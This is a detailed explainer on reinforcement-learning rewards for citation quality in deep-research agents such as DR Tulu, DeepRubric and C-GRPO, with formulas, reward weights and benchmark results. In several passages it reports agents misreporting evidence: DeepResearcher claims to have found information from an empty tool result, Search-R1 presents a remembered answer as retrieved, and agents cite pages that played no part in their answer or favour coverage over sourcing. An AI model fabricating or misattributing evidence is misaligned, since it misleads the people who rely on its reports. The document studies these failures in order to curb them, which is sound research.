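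Li and colleagues dropped the references in the final stage of AgentCPM-Report's training so that the agent could move away from the larger model's path. In that stage, a judge scored whole reports for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, the same four qualities that OPPO's team rewarded in O-Researcher. None of these covers citations, so the citation reward was active during the 200 steps of the middle stage but not during the last 50 steps.

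### How hard to punish an invented source

The developers disagree most about how to score fabricated citations. If a passage has ten claims and ten citations, nine of them sound and one invented, DR Tulu's formula gives a citation reward of 0.9, because the average F1 and the share of valid identifiers are both 0.9. AgentCPM-Report's rule gives the same passage a citation score of 0.

*AgentCPM-Report*'s rule sharply separates rollouts with no invented sources from all others, which gives methods such as GRPO a strong signal if the group contains both kinds. When every rollout has at least one invented source, they all score 0 on this term, so the model can't learn from it that one invented source is better than five. The rule probably suits single passages better than long reports, where there are many more chances for an error.

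*Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) has a rule between these two. Its agent collects abstracts that support or refute a medical claim, and gives each one's PMID (its number in the PubMed database of medical papers) and the most important sentences. A rule-based check looks for invented PMIDs and also for invented sentences. The penalty is the share of evidence that fails the check:

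$$R_{\text{hallucination}} = \frac{\text{hallucinated pieces of evidence}}{\text{all pieces of evidence}}$$

The penalty is the fraction of entries that contain an invention, so one in ten gives 0.1. If a report lists five abstracts, one with a made-up number and another with a made-up quotation, the penalty is 0.4. The made-up quotation would pass a lookup like DR Tulu's, because the paper exists. A program can catch it without a judge by checking whether the quoted words appear in the source, which wouldn't work for a paraphrase.

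A separate model scores how likely each abstract is to support or refute the claim, and these scores form the evidence reward. The agent may keep abstracts that contradict its verdict, and their scores count too. If only abstracts that agreed with the verdict counted, the agent would learn to leave out contrary studies.

*Thomson* (2026) describes a factuality reward in which the training software compares a report's claims with the evidence and puts unsupported claims in the same class as uncited ones. The software also cross-checks the claims against one another, which the other designs don't do. This could help with summary sentences. DeepRubric's judge gives full marks to an uncited summary of cited claims and isn't instructed to check whether the summary follows from them.

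In the same training, a judge labels every sentence as material, supporting or non-essential, and the reward is the average weight of the labels. A sentence is material if removing it would change the advice. DR Tulu's citation reward tends to do the opposite, because each connecting sentence that needs no source raises the average F1.

### What the citation reward is worth in the total

The citation reward is one term among several, and its influence depends partly on its weight. Two of the agents have published weights:

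| Term | DeepRubric | Dr.Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Citation reward | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Format | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Number of searches | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Length of the report | none | 0.05 |

DeepRubric and Dr.Credit both base 60% of the citation reward on whether the sources support the claims. That is 12% of the total reward in DeepRubric and 9% in Dr.Credit.

Because the program averages over claims, a single citation has very little effect on a long report's reward. If a report makes 40 claims, turning one of them from unsupported to fully supported adds 0.003 to DeepRubric's total. Each additional distinct source, up to the sixth, adds 0.0027. Including any citation tag adds 0.04 through the format term, about as much as fixing 13 claims, though this bonus soon stops mattering if all rollouts receive it.

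A small gain on the rubric changes the reward more than several unsupported claims do. Both agents' judges score each criterion from 0 to 4. If a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, one extra point on one criterion adds 0.0125 to the reward in DeepRubric and 0.0175 in Dr.Credit. In a 40-claim report, that is more than the reward lost to four unsupported claims in DeepRubric and seven in Dr.Credit. An agent that has to choose between covering another point and checking its sources will usually get a higher reward by covering the point.

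DeepRubric's rubric includes some factual criteria. For these, the judge receives the criterion and evidence from the documents that Zhu, Wei and colleagues used to write it, so the judge can tell whether the report states the fact correctly. But a report can meet a factual criterion while citing the wrong page, and only the citation reward would detect the error.

The DR Tulu appendix that defines the citation, search and format rewards doesn't give their weights relative to the rubric score, and refers readers to the code. The paper does report when the citation reward was active, which depended largely on cost. Support and relevance are judged separately, so a report with 30 cited and 10 uncited claims could take 70 judge calls. Shao and colleagues scored eight rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step, so reports of that length would require almost 18,000 calls per step for the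 citations alone.

The weight of the citation reward was set to zero after step 650, when the reward had levelled off and the calls were slowing the training down. The reward was switched on again from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000, because the agent's citations had become worse.

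## Does the citation reward improve the citations?

DR Tulu cited its sources much more accurately after reinforcement learning than before. It is less clear how much the citation reward contributed, because Shao and colleagues report no run that left out the reward from the start. They did switch it off partway through training, with mixed results.

### Citations before and after reinforcement learning

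The change is easiest to see on ScholarQA-CS2 (SQAv2 for short), the benchmark of scientific questions described earlier. Shao and colleagues trained the agent with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and tested it on 100 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, so the gains below carried over to a judge that the agent had not trained with.

| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
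| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After SFT on about 16,000 rollouts | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| After 4,000 GRPO steps | 90.5 | 71.6 |

The share of citations that failed to support their claims fell from roughly 35% after SFT to under 10% at the end of training. Recall stayed lower than precision, and more than a quarter of the final model's claims still lacked full support from their citations.

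DR Tulu's average score over four benchmarks rose more during SFT than during reinforcement learning, but its citation precision rose more during reinforcement learning, by 25.2 points compared with 11.6 during SFT. Training on the full set of examples slightly lowered the citation scores, and reinforcement learning then made up the loss.

SQAv2's overall score is the mean of four measures: rubric coverage, answer precision (how much of the answer is relevant), citation precision and citation recall. An agent that never cites can therefore get at most half the marks. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 89.5 for rubric coverage and 96.4 for answer precision, but only 46.5 overall.

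DR Tulu's overall score rose by 16.0 points during reinforcement learning, from 72.3 to 88.3. The score is the average of four measures. The two citation measures rose by 25.2 and 20.0 points, which accounts for 11.3 of the 16.0 points.

### The commercial systems of 2025

On the same benchmark, DR Tulu had better citation scores than much larger commercial systems:

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall | Words per citation |
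|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 90.5 | 71.6 | 53 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 | 81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 68.5 | 29.4 | 152 |
| GPT-5 with its own search | 67.8 | 45.6 | 84 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 47.3 | 37.6 | not given |
| GPT-5 with DR Tulu's search tools | 42.5 | 33.7 | not given |
| Ai2 ScholarQA, running on Claude Sonnet | 92.4 | 81.2 | 34 |

The last column is the average answer length divided by the average number of citations, assuming the published lengths are in words.

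The comparison is slightly uneven because the judge received different kinds of text for different systems. OpenAI Deep Research and GPT-5 with its own search give only web addresses, so Shao and colleagues scraped the cited pages and passed the text to the judge. For DR Tulu, the judge could read the passages that the agent had cited. If a website blocks the scraper, or a page has changed since the system read it, a sound citation can count as unsupported. A full page can also help a system, because it may contain support that a short passage lacks. Perplexity scored 47.3 here but 90.24 for citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, which also suggests that the scores depend heavily on the benchmark.

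Scraping probably doesn't explain the result for GPT-5 with DR Tulu's tools, since those tools return the same kind of passages that DR Tulu cites. GPT-5 also wrote most of DR Tulu's training examples, yet after SFT alone DR Tulu had better citation scores than GPT-5.

Recall seems to depend partly on how often a system cites. Gemini 3 Pro cites about once every 152 words and has the lowest recall in the table, while Ai2 ScholarQA cites once every 34 words and has the highest. Ai2 ScholarQA is a fixed program that collects all its search results before it writes, and it beat DR Tulu on both measures. Good citations can therefore come from a system's design as well as from its model's training.

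Shao and colleagues also tested DR Tulu on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, without extra training for the task. One measure was the share of cited statements that agreed with the source text. They report that DR Tulu did substantially better than Qwen3-8B with the same search tools and was competitive with the commercial systems. The comparison covers SFT and reinforcement learning together, so it can't isolate the effect of any one reward.

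### Two runs, with and without the reward

In the most direct test of the citation reward, Shao and colleagues made two copies of the model at step 650 of reinforcement learning and trained both to step 1,300. The settings were identical, except that only one copy kept the citation reward.

| | HealthBench | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the citation reward | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
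| Without it | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The run without the citation reward did slightly better on average across the four benchmarks, and even on SQAv2, the only one for which the team publishes citation scores elsewhere. Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubric reward, not the citation reward, produced most of DR Tulu's gains. That conclusion is reasonable for overall report quality.

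The experiment provides much less evidence about citations. Both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison shows the effect of removing the reward rather than never using it. An agent that has learned to cite well may keep doing so for some time without the reward.

The reward had also levelled off by step 650. As the GRPO example showed, a reward term has no effect on training when all the rollouts in a group score the same on it. A flat average doesn't prove that this had happened, because rollouts can still differ within a group while the average stays flat. But if they scored nearly the same, keeping the reward and removing it would give similar results.

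Noise is another problem, since there was only one run of each kind. The final DR Tulu model scored 88.3 on SQAv2 in the main results and 87.2 in a second evaluation with the same browsing tool. That 1.1-point gap is larger than the 0.3-point gap between the two runs. Some variation comes from the search engine. When Shao and colleagues sent the same queries to Google twice, a short time apart, on average fewer than eight of the top ten results appeared both times.

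The published results of this experiment include no separate figures for citation precision and recall. The SQAv2 score can stay level while citations get worse if the answers improve in other ways, as happened in DR Tulu's main training run.

### What happened after the reward was off

In the main run, the citation reward was off from step 650 to step 3,350. Zhu and colleagues, who used DR Tulu as a baseline for DeepRubric, list separate scores for two points in between. Here they are with the scores that Shao and colleagues give for the start and the end of the run:

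| GRPO step | Citation reward | Citation precision | Citation recall | Rubric coverage | SQAv2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (after SFT) | not yet active | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 | 72.3 |
| 1,000 | off for 350 steps | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| 1,900 | off for 1,250 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 | 86.8 |
| 4,000 | on again for 650 steps | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 | 88.3 |

Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, precision fell by 2.0 points and recall by 2.4, while rubric coverage rose by 4.8. The overall score moved by only 0.1, so it did not show these changes.

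These figures give some support to the idea that rubrics are enough. At step 1,000, after 350 steps without the citation reward, precision was as high as at the end of training, so the agent did not lose its citing habits as soon as the reward stopped.

These results also fit a slow decline in citation quality without the reward. Shao and colleagues noticed a drop before they switched the reward back on, although they publish no scores from just before step 3,350. At the slow rate of decline seen between steps 1,000 and 1,900, the copy without the reward would have lost about 1.4 points of precision and 1.7 points of recall between steps 650 and 1,300. That would lower the SQAv2 average by about 0.8, which is within the noise, so the experiment with two runs was too short to detect the decline.

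The two findings are compatible. Once DR Tulu had learned to cite, it apparently kept most of the skill for hundreds of steps without the reward and lost a little of it gradually.

It is harder to say why the citations got worse, because no parallel run kept the reward on between steps 650 and 3,350. During that period, the team also ran out of credits for its search service, and the agent trained for a time on search calls that returned only errors. The two middle checkpoints come from a different paper, and a change of two points is not much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations.

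DeepRubric's results are another reason for caution. When Zhu and colleagues extended its training from 140 to 285 steps on the same questions, its SQAv2 score fell from 86.0 to 84.5, even though its citation reward was active. They don't report citation scores for the longer run, so the drop may have come from other parts of the benchmark.

When the reward came back, DR Tulu's precision recovered but its recall did not. The final recall of 71.6 is the lowest of the three reinforcement learning checkpoints, possibly because the agent was covering more of the rubric and making more claims, some without adequate sources. Under DeepRubric's and Dr.Credit's weights, an agent gains more reward from the extra coverage than it loses from the poorly sourced claims, and the same may be true of DR Tulu.

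### Who taught the agent to cite

Precision rose by 25 points between the end of SFT and step 1,000, and the citation reward was active for most of that time. The two-run experiment and the later switching do not test whether the rubric and format rewards alone could have produced the same rise.

In a different set of runs, Shao and colleagues trained an early version of the model for 500 steps with several kinds of rubric. The simplest was a single list for all questions, which asked for comprehensive coverage, thorough discussion, few factual errors and a coherent focus, but didn't mention sources. After training with this list, the model's scores fell on the three benchmarks without a separate citation score: from 37.5 to 36.0 on HealthBench, from 68.6 to 65.0 on ResearchQA and from 39.4 to 37.5 on DeepResearch Bench. On SQAv2, which has one, its score rose from 73.4 to 80.6.

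The team normally switched off the citation reward after step 650 in such experiments, so it was presumably active throughout these shorter runs. The most likely explanation for the pattern is that the citation reward improved the citations while the weak rubric did little for the rest of the answer, though again there are no separate citation scores to confirm this. The runs used only scientific questions, which could also have favoured SQAv2, but the score on ResearchQA fell even though its questions are academic too.

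O-Researcher, whose reward had no citation term, gained less than three points of citation accuracy during reinforcement learning. Its base model, training and benchmark all differed from DR Tulu's, so this is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

If the citation reward did improve DR Tulu's citations, a strong judge wasn't necessary. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, DR Tulu scored 85.3 on SQAv2 after 1,000 steps, compared with 85.8 in the original run.

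### DeepRubric's citations

DeepRubric-8B started from the same base model as DR Tulu and had a similar citation reward throughout its reinforcement learning. On SQAv2, Zhu and colleagues report these results:

| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT on 200 rollouts | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| After 75 GRPO steps | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| After 140 GRPO steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |

DeepRubric's final scores are almost the same as DR Tulu's, but it started reinforcement learning with much higher precision. It had a precision of 83.9 after imitating only 200 rollouts written by GPT-5.1, compared with 65.3 for DR Tulu after about 16,000 rollouts. Reinforcement learning then added 7.6 points to DeepRubric's precision, less than a third of what it added to DR Tulu's. DeepRubric had apparently learned by imitation some of what DR Tulu learned during reinforcement learning.

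Recall rose by almost 11 points in the first 75 steps and then stopped rising, although the reward was still active. The remaining uncited claims may have been too few, or too similar across rollouts, for the reward to correct them. The citation reward is also a small part of the total reward.

Zhu and colleagues compared different rubrics for DeepRubric but didn't test it without the citation reward. After 75 steps, the SQAv2 score ranged from 80.6, with rubrics that a model wrote from search results for the question, to 85.1, with rubrics from their own method. The rubrics clearly affect the score, but the published comparison doesn't separate their effect on citations from their effect on coverage.

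Zhu and colleagues also asked people to compare the two agents' citations, which avoids relying on LLM judges. Three evaluators with research experience read 30 pairs of reports without knowing which agent had written which, and the majority decided each pair. For citation quality, DeepRubric won 11 pairs, DR Tulu won 7, and 12 were ties. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven among the 18 decided pairs would occur by chance almost half the time. They treat the result only as a check that people's preferences favor the same agent as the automatic scores. Since both agents trained with a citation reward, the comparison can't show how much the reward improves citations.

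### AgentCPM-Report's missing citation scores

AgentCPM-Report could have provided a useful test of the citation reward, because its developers dropped it for the last stage of training. Citation scores from the end of each stage would have shown whether citations improved with the reward and then declined without it.

*AgentCPM-Report* gives DeepResearch Bench scores for report quality at every stage, but not the benchmark's citation scores. The overall score rose from 46.73 after SFT to 48.81 after the middle stage and 50.11 at the end.

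In DeepResearchGym, a judge rates reports on six qualities, including support. The agent averaged 98.48 and scored 100 for depth, breadth and insight. If the average is a simple mean on a scale up to 100, clarity, balance and support add up to 290.88, so support must be at least 90.88. This rating is high, but it applies to the finished model and doesn't measure citation precision.

The average number of passages the agent wrote per report also rose during training, from 21.24 after SFT to 39.51 at the end. If the number of citations per passage and the share of bad citations stayed constant, a report from the final model would contain almost twice as many bad citations as one written after SFT.

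## How can a reward for the right answer also depend on the sources?

When a question has a short known answer, developers can reward the correct answer first and add to that reward when the agent's sources support it. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed design of this kind in *Chaining the Evidence*. Their training method, C-GRPO, combines an outcome reward with a sourcing reward, which they call citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR).

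### Two correct answers to one question

One of their training questions starts with a charity that raises money for three health organisations. The clues lead through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway to a scenic road, and the question asks which body took over the road in the early 1970s. The answer is the St. Lawrence Parks Commission in Ontario.

An agent trained on the outcome reward alone answered this question correctly in 21 rounds without identifying the city. In its reasoning, it considered Ottawa and St. Paul, rejected both, and settled for a citation about the transfer of the road, "which is the core". Its answer cites two Wikipedia pages about roads. An agent trained with C-GRPO took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston, and cited eight pages that cover the chain from the charity to the road. Both answers earn an outcome reward of 1.

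Zhang and colleagues call the first agent's method a shortcut, because the last few clues were enough to find the answer. The method fails on questions where they are not. On a harder question about a pair of spies, the outcome-trained agent got stuck, guessed "American", and cited a page that describes the novelist David Ignatius as American. The C-GRPO agent gave the correct answer, "Australian".

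Zhang and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the difference, but even the better answer has a weak citation. The question describes a spy who blew his cover to a group of foreign officers, while the article the C-GRPO agent found mentions a former acquaintance instead. The mismatch appears in the agent's reasoning, but the agent still cites the article.

### Splitting the question into facts

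CaRR takes advantage of how developers build such questions. A program walks through a knowledge graph, a database of facts linking people, places and things. It connects several facts and replaces most of the names with vague descriptions, so the agent should find each fact on the way to the answer. Before training, a language model turns each question back into a list of single facts, with placeholders for the hidden names. The list stays fixed during training.

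Zhang and colleagues give the model an example with 14 facts about an Asian political movement. These are four of them, with E0 standing for the final answer:

- E1 is the birthplace of a notable female activist, E3.
- E7, a political movement, had a central institution, E12, for ideological guidance and information control.
- E12 initially included five operational units, including E0.
- E0 was the unit that managed current affairs and media reports.

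When a rollout ends, an LLM judge and a program make three checks on the agent's final response.

1. **Names.** The judge looks for an explicit name for every placeholder. A fact passes only if the response names all the entities in it. The names do not have to match the ones that the question's developers had in mind.
2. **Sources.** The program collects the web addresses cited in the response, up to a cap of 20, and gathers everything the agent saw of those pages. The judge then decides whether this combined text fully supports each fact that passed the names check.
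3. **Connections.** Starting from the answer, the program follows shared entities from one supported fact to the next and discards any fact it can't reach.

The rubric reward is the share of facts that remain:

$$R_r = \frac{\text{named, supported and connected facts}}{\text{all facts in the question}}$$

Suppose an agent names everything in the 14-fact example except E12, the central institution. The three facts that mention E12 fail the names check. Even if the cited pages support the other 11, only one of them mentions E0, and the three failed facts were the only link between E0 and the other ten. The program discards those ten, so the reward is 1/14, or 0.07. If the program didn't check for links to E0, an agent could earn credit for a village and an activist that fit the descriptions but have nothing to do with its answer.

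CaRR's source check is looser than DR Tulu's in one respect, because the judge looks for each fact anywhere in the cited pages, not only in the passages cited for it. CaRR therefore does not penalize citations next to the wrong sentence, irrelevant citations, or unsupported claims that are not among the question's facts. In benchmark terms, it is closer to citation recall than to citation precision.

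### Paying for sources only when the answer is right

C-GRPO combines the rubric reward with the outcome reward, $R_o$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R = (1 - \alpha)\,R_o + \alpha\,R_o\,\hat{R}_r \qquad \hat{R}_r = \frac{R_r}{\text{highest } R_r \text{ in the group}}$$

Zhang and colleagues set the weight α to 0.3. Because $R_o$ multiplies both terms, a wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent sourced it. Here is an invented group of four rollouts on the 14-fact question:

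| Rollout | Answer | Facts that pass all checks | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 12 | 1.0 | +0.95 |
| 2 | correct | 6 | 0.85 | +0.55 |
| 3 | correct | 0 | 0.7 | +0.16 |
| 4 | wrong | 9 | 0 | −1.66 |

The correct answer without sourcing still has a positive advantage in this group, so training makes it slightly more likely. If rollout 4 had also given the right answer with no sourcing, every rollout would be correct, and training would make the unsourced answers less likely. The rewards would be 1.0, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.7, and the advantages would be +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. An outcome reward alone would give the model nothing to learn from that group. The size of α also wouldn't matter in that group, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. The formula therefore pushes hardest for sourcing on questions that the agent can already answer.

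The sourcing score is relative to the best rollout in the group, so a rollout that supports only two of 14 facts still scores 1 if no other rollout supports more. The best rollout can be one with a wrong answer, so a wrong answer with very good sourcing can lower the reward of every correct one.

### What outcome-only training did to the sources

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 832 rollouts from a stronger model, GLM-4.6, then reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions, with eight rollouts per question. Afterward, they counted cited pages and facts on questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, using only questions that all the 30B agents had answered correctly. The questions had 10.1 facts on average.

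| 30B agent | Pages cited | Facts named | Facts supported | Facts connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| After outcome-only GRPO | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| After C-GRPO | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Outcome-only training made the sourcing worse than it was after imitation. The agent cited fewer pages, and the number of supported facts fell by about 15%. Shorter answers explain only part of this drop, because the share of fully named facts that had support also fell, from 78% to 71%.

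C-GRPO raised the number of supported facts to 6.6, 1.3 more than outcome-only training but only 0.4 more than SFT. Most of its advantage over outcome-only training thus came from preventing a decline from the SFT level. Even with C-GRPO, the agent could document an unbroken chain to the answer for only about half of the facts.

These figures use the same three checks as the reward, so they show that the agent got better at what it was rewarded for. They give little evidence of whether each citation supports the sentence next to it. Zhang and colleagues do not report the number of questions, and questions that every agent solved are probably among the easier ones.

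The number of tool calls per rollout supports the same conclusion. It fell early in training under both rewards, as the agents learned to finish before they ran out of room. It then rose slightly and fell again under the outcome reward, but kept rising under C-GRPO.

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) saw a related pattern in DeepResearcher, an earlier agent rewarded only for format and the correct answer. After they retrained it with an extra information tool, it made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that reads pages. In another test, they replaced a tool's results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. Ma and colleagues call this behaviour consistent, but they give only one example and no count.

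O-Researcher's small gain in citation accuracy is a partial counterexample. But its reward scored whole reports and gave the agent credit for opening pages, while an outcome reward for a short answer does neither.

### Accuracy on four search benchmarks

In these experiments, accuracy rose along with the quality of sourcing. Zhang and colleagues tested each agent with a context window of 64,000 tokens, the size used in its reinforcement learning, and with one of 128,000. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the larger size and simple averages at both sizes. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and E-GRPO is a rival method that gives partial credit to wrong answers.

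| Agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | Average, 128k | Average, 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, after SFT | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 30.3 | 22.8 |
| 4B, outcome-only GRPO | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 28.7 | 27.8 |
| 4B, E-GRPO | 14.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 30.5 | 28.5 |
| 4B, C-GRPO | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 36.6 | 32.8 |
| 30B, after SFT | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
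| 30B, outcome-only GRPO | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 | 37.0 | 35.6 |
| 30B, E-GRPO | 18.5 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 38.4 | 33.7 |
| 30B, C-GRPO | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 43.0 | 38.2 |

Outcome-only training helped at 64,000 tokens, but at 128,000 both models did slightly worse than after SFT. Doubling the tokens raised their averages by only about one point, compared with four to five points for the C-GRPO agents. This fits the fall in tool calls, since an agent that stops at the first plausible answer has little use for more tokens.

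Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times on the three smaller benchmarks. Repeating the evaluation does not show how much the results would change with a second training run, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence of a real difference. C-GRPO's lead over outcome-only training at 128,000 tokens averages six to eight points and appears at both model sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

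### Which parts of the reward matter

Zhang and colleagues varied the reward for the 4B model and tested each version at 128,000 tokens.

| Version of the reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (outcome only) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 28.7 |
| α = 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 30.8 |
| α = 0.3 (full C-GRPO) | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 36.6 |
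| α = 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 | 32.4 |
| α = 0.3, no names check | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 34.3 |
| α = 0.3, no connections check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 31.9 |
| α = 0.3, rubric reward for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 27.1 |

Accuracy peaked at a weight of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger weight distracts the model from finding the right answer. Without the connections check, agents learned to collect entities that satisfied isolated facts but had no bearing on the answer, so removing this check lowered accuracy more than removing the names check did.

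The worst version also gave the rubric reward to wrong answers, and it did worse than using no rubric reward. The problem arises in groups with few correct answers, which are common early in training. Suppose that six of eight rollouts reach the length limit and earn 0, one is correct and well sourced and earns 1.0, and one is wrong but equally well sourced and earns 0.3. The mean is 0.16, so the wrong rollout's normalized advantage is +0.41 and training makes it more likely.

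Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, consider credit for wrong answers a benefit. Their method, E-GRPO, gives 1 for a correct answer. For a wrong one it gives:

$$R = \alpha \cdot \frac{\text{share of the question's entities named in the agent's reasoning}}{\text{highest such share in the group}}$$

One of their examples asks who directed the 1997 film that starred the actor who won an Academy Award for *The Revenant*. If the agent identifies the actor and the film but names the wrong director, it earns partial credit. If it misunderstands the question, it earns 0. The program searches the agent's reasoning text for exact names and doesn't check sources, so a name the agent remembers counts as much as one it found.

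Zhao and colleagues also got their best results with α at 0.3. Their 30B model gained 0.6 to 1.4 points over ordinary GRPO on each of the four benchmarks in the table above. When Zhang and colleagues ran E-GRPO on their own models and data, it beat outcome-only training by one to two points on average at 128,000 tokens. But the 30B model did worse with it at 64,000 tokens, and E-GRPO trailed on BrowseComp in every comparison.

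Credit for wrong answers did less harm in E-GRPO than in the failed version of C-GRPO, perhaps partly because E-GRPO's rewards for right and wrong answers are further apart. In E-GRPO, a correct answer always earns at least 0.7 more than a wrong one. In the failed version of C-GRPO, a correct answer without sources would earn 0.7 and a wrong answer with the best sources 0.3, a gap of only 0.4.

None of the ablations removes only the source check. Zhang and colleagues didn't train an agent that earned credit for naming and connecting every fact without supporting the facts from cited pages. The gains in accuracy might therefore come from making the agent work through the whole question, with the citations contributing little. A comparison with E-GRPO can't settle this, because E-GRPO also differs in which rollouts it rewards and where it looks for the names.

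### From short answers to reports

CaRR needs questions that state all their requirements. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since open-ended requests for reports often leave some out. They tested whether the training carries over to such requests by running their agents on DeepResearch Bench. The 30B model's overall score was 37.51 after SFT, 39.30 after outcome-only training and 41.99 after C-GRPO. The 4B model's corresponding scores were 33.81, 34.79 and 37.51.

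This is the benchmark's report-quality score. The C-GRPO agents wrote better reports by the judge's standards, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the benchmark's citation scores, so we don't know whether the agents also sourced their reports better.

### Declaring where the answer came from

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, use a much simpler check. Each time their agent searches, it receives two sets of material. One contains passages from Wikipedia. The other contains facts that the model lists from memory in a separate call, in which it sees only the search query. Before answering, the agent has to declare its source by writing "internal" or "external", and a program checks by exact matching whether the answer agrees with the set it named. The reward is:

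$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{match}}$$

One test question asks where the Louisiana Purchase was signed. Search-R1 retrieved three passages, none of which mentioned Paris, and then answered "Paris" as though it had found the answer in them. Under this reward, an agent that did the same and declared "external" would lose the 0.1. It would earn the 0.1 if it declared "internal" and Paris was on the list from memory.

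Unlike in C-GRPO, an answer that matches its declared source earns the source reward even if it is wrong. With a valid format, a correct answer earns 1.3 if it matches its declared source and 1.2 if it doesn't, while a wrong answer earns 0.3 or 0.2. When every answer in a group is wrong, the source match alone determines which rollouts the model learns from.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each agent's reasoning or answer depended on the material in front of it. They call a failure evidence fabrication. This is broader than a fabricated citation, since the agents do not cite individual pages. The rates for the 3B agents were:

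| Agent | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08% | 7.57% | 24.14% |
| SOAR without the source term | 6.75% | 2.75% | 10.79% |
| SOAR | 4.05% | 1.34% | 6.92% |

More than three-quarters of the fall came from the two-source arrangement and the rest from the reward. The comparison with Search-R1 may also overstate SOAR's advantage. The judge is told to count reasoning as grounded if it rests on material in the information block, which in SOAR includes the model's own recollections. The same fact from memory could count as fabricated for Search-R1 and as grounded for SOAR. Both versions of SOAR use the two-source arrangement, so the drop from 6.75% to 4.05% between them is better evidence of the reward's effect.

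The reward also improved accuracy slightly. On four sets of multi-step questions, the 3B agent averaged 33.3% with the source term, 31.9% without it, and 29.4% with neither the term nor the two-source arrangement. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the checker instead of the exact-match program made almost no difference. However, exact matching suits answers of a few words, and a reader cannot tell from "external" which passage to look at.

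### Testing whether the evidence made a difference

An agent can cite a genuine, relevant page that played no part in its answer. Ma and colleagues designed Proof-of-Use to detect this. After every tool result, their agent states whether the result was helpful and, if so, gives the identifiers of the useful passages. The reward is the average of three terms:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{sensitivity}} + R_{\text{answer}}}{3}$$

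The citation term is the average of the step scores, where a step scores +1 if the identifiers exist and the statement is consistent, and −1 otherwise. For the sensitivity term, the software picks a step, replaces the cited passages with unrelated text, and measures the drop in the agent's probability of calling the result helpful. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a score of 0.6. If the agent had called the result unhelpful, the software inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in that probability instead. The answer term is at first mostly a judge's rating of how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and it shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

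This reward can rank rollouts in the opposite order from C-GRPO. Late in training, when the answer term depends almost entirely on correctness, a wrong answer with valid citations and a sensitivity of 0.6 scores about 0.53. A correct answer with invalid citations at every step scores about 0, assuming the sensitivity term is 0 when there is no valid step to test.

The agent still answered more questions correctly than DeepResearcher on all seven question sets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, it got 78.0% right, compared with 66.6% for DeepResearcher. When Ma and colleagues removed the evidence-support part of the answer term, training became unstable and often collapsed. They report results for answers and tool use, but not for how well the final agent's citations support its claims.

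*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model uses evidence without relying on citations. Two small classifiers use the model's internal activations to estimate b, the probability that it could have answered without searching, and d, the probability that its answer would change if the retrieved text were removed. A correct answer after a search earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to d × (1 − b), less a penalty for searching more than once. With d at 0.9, the product is 0.72 if b is 0.2, but only 0.09 if b is 0.9, meaning the model probably knew the answer already. A wrong answer earns no bonus, as in C-GRPO. Cheng and colleagues report competitive accuracy with fewer searches and answers that depend more on the evidence, but the answers give readers no sources to check.

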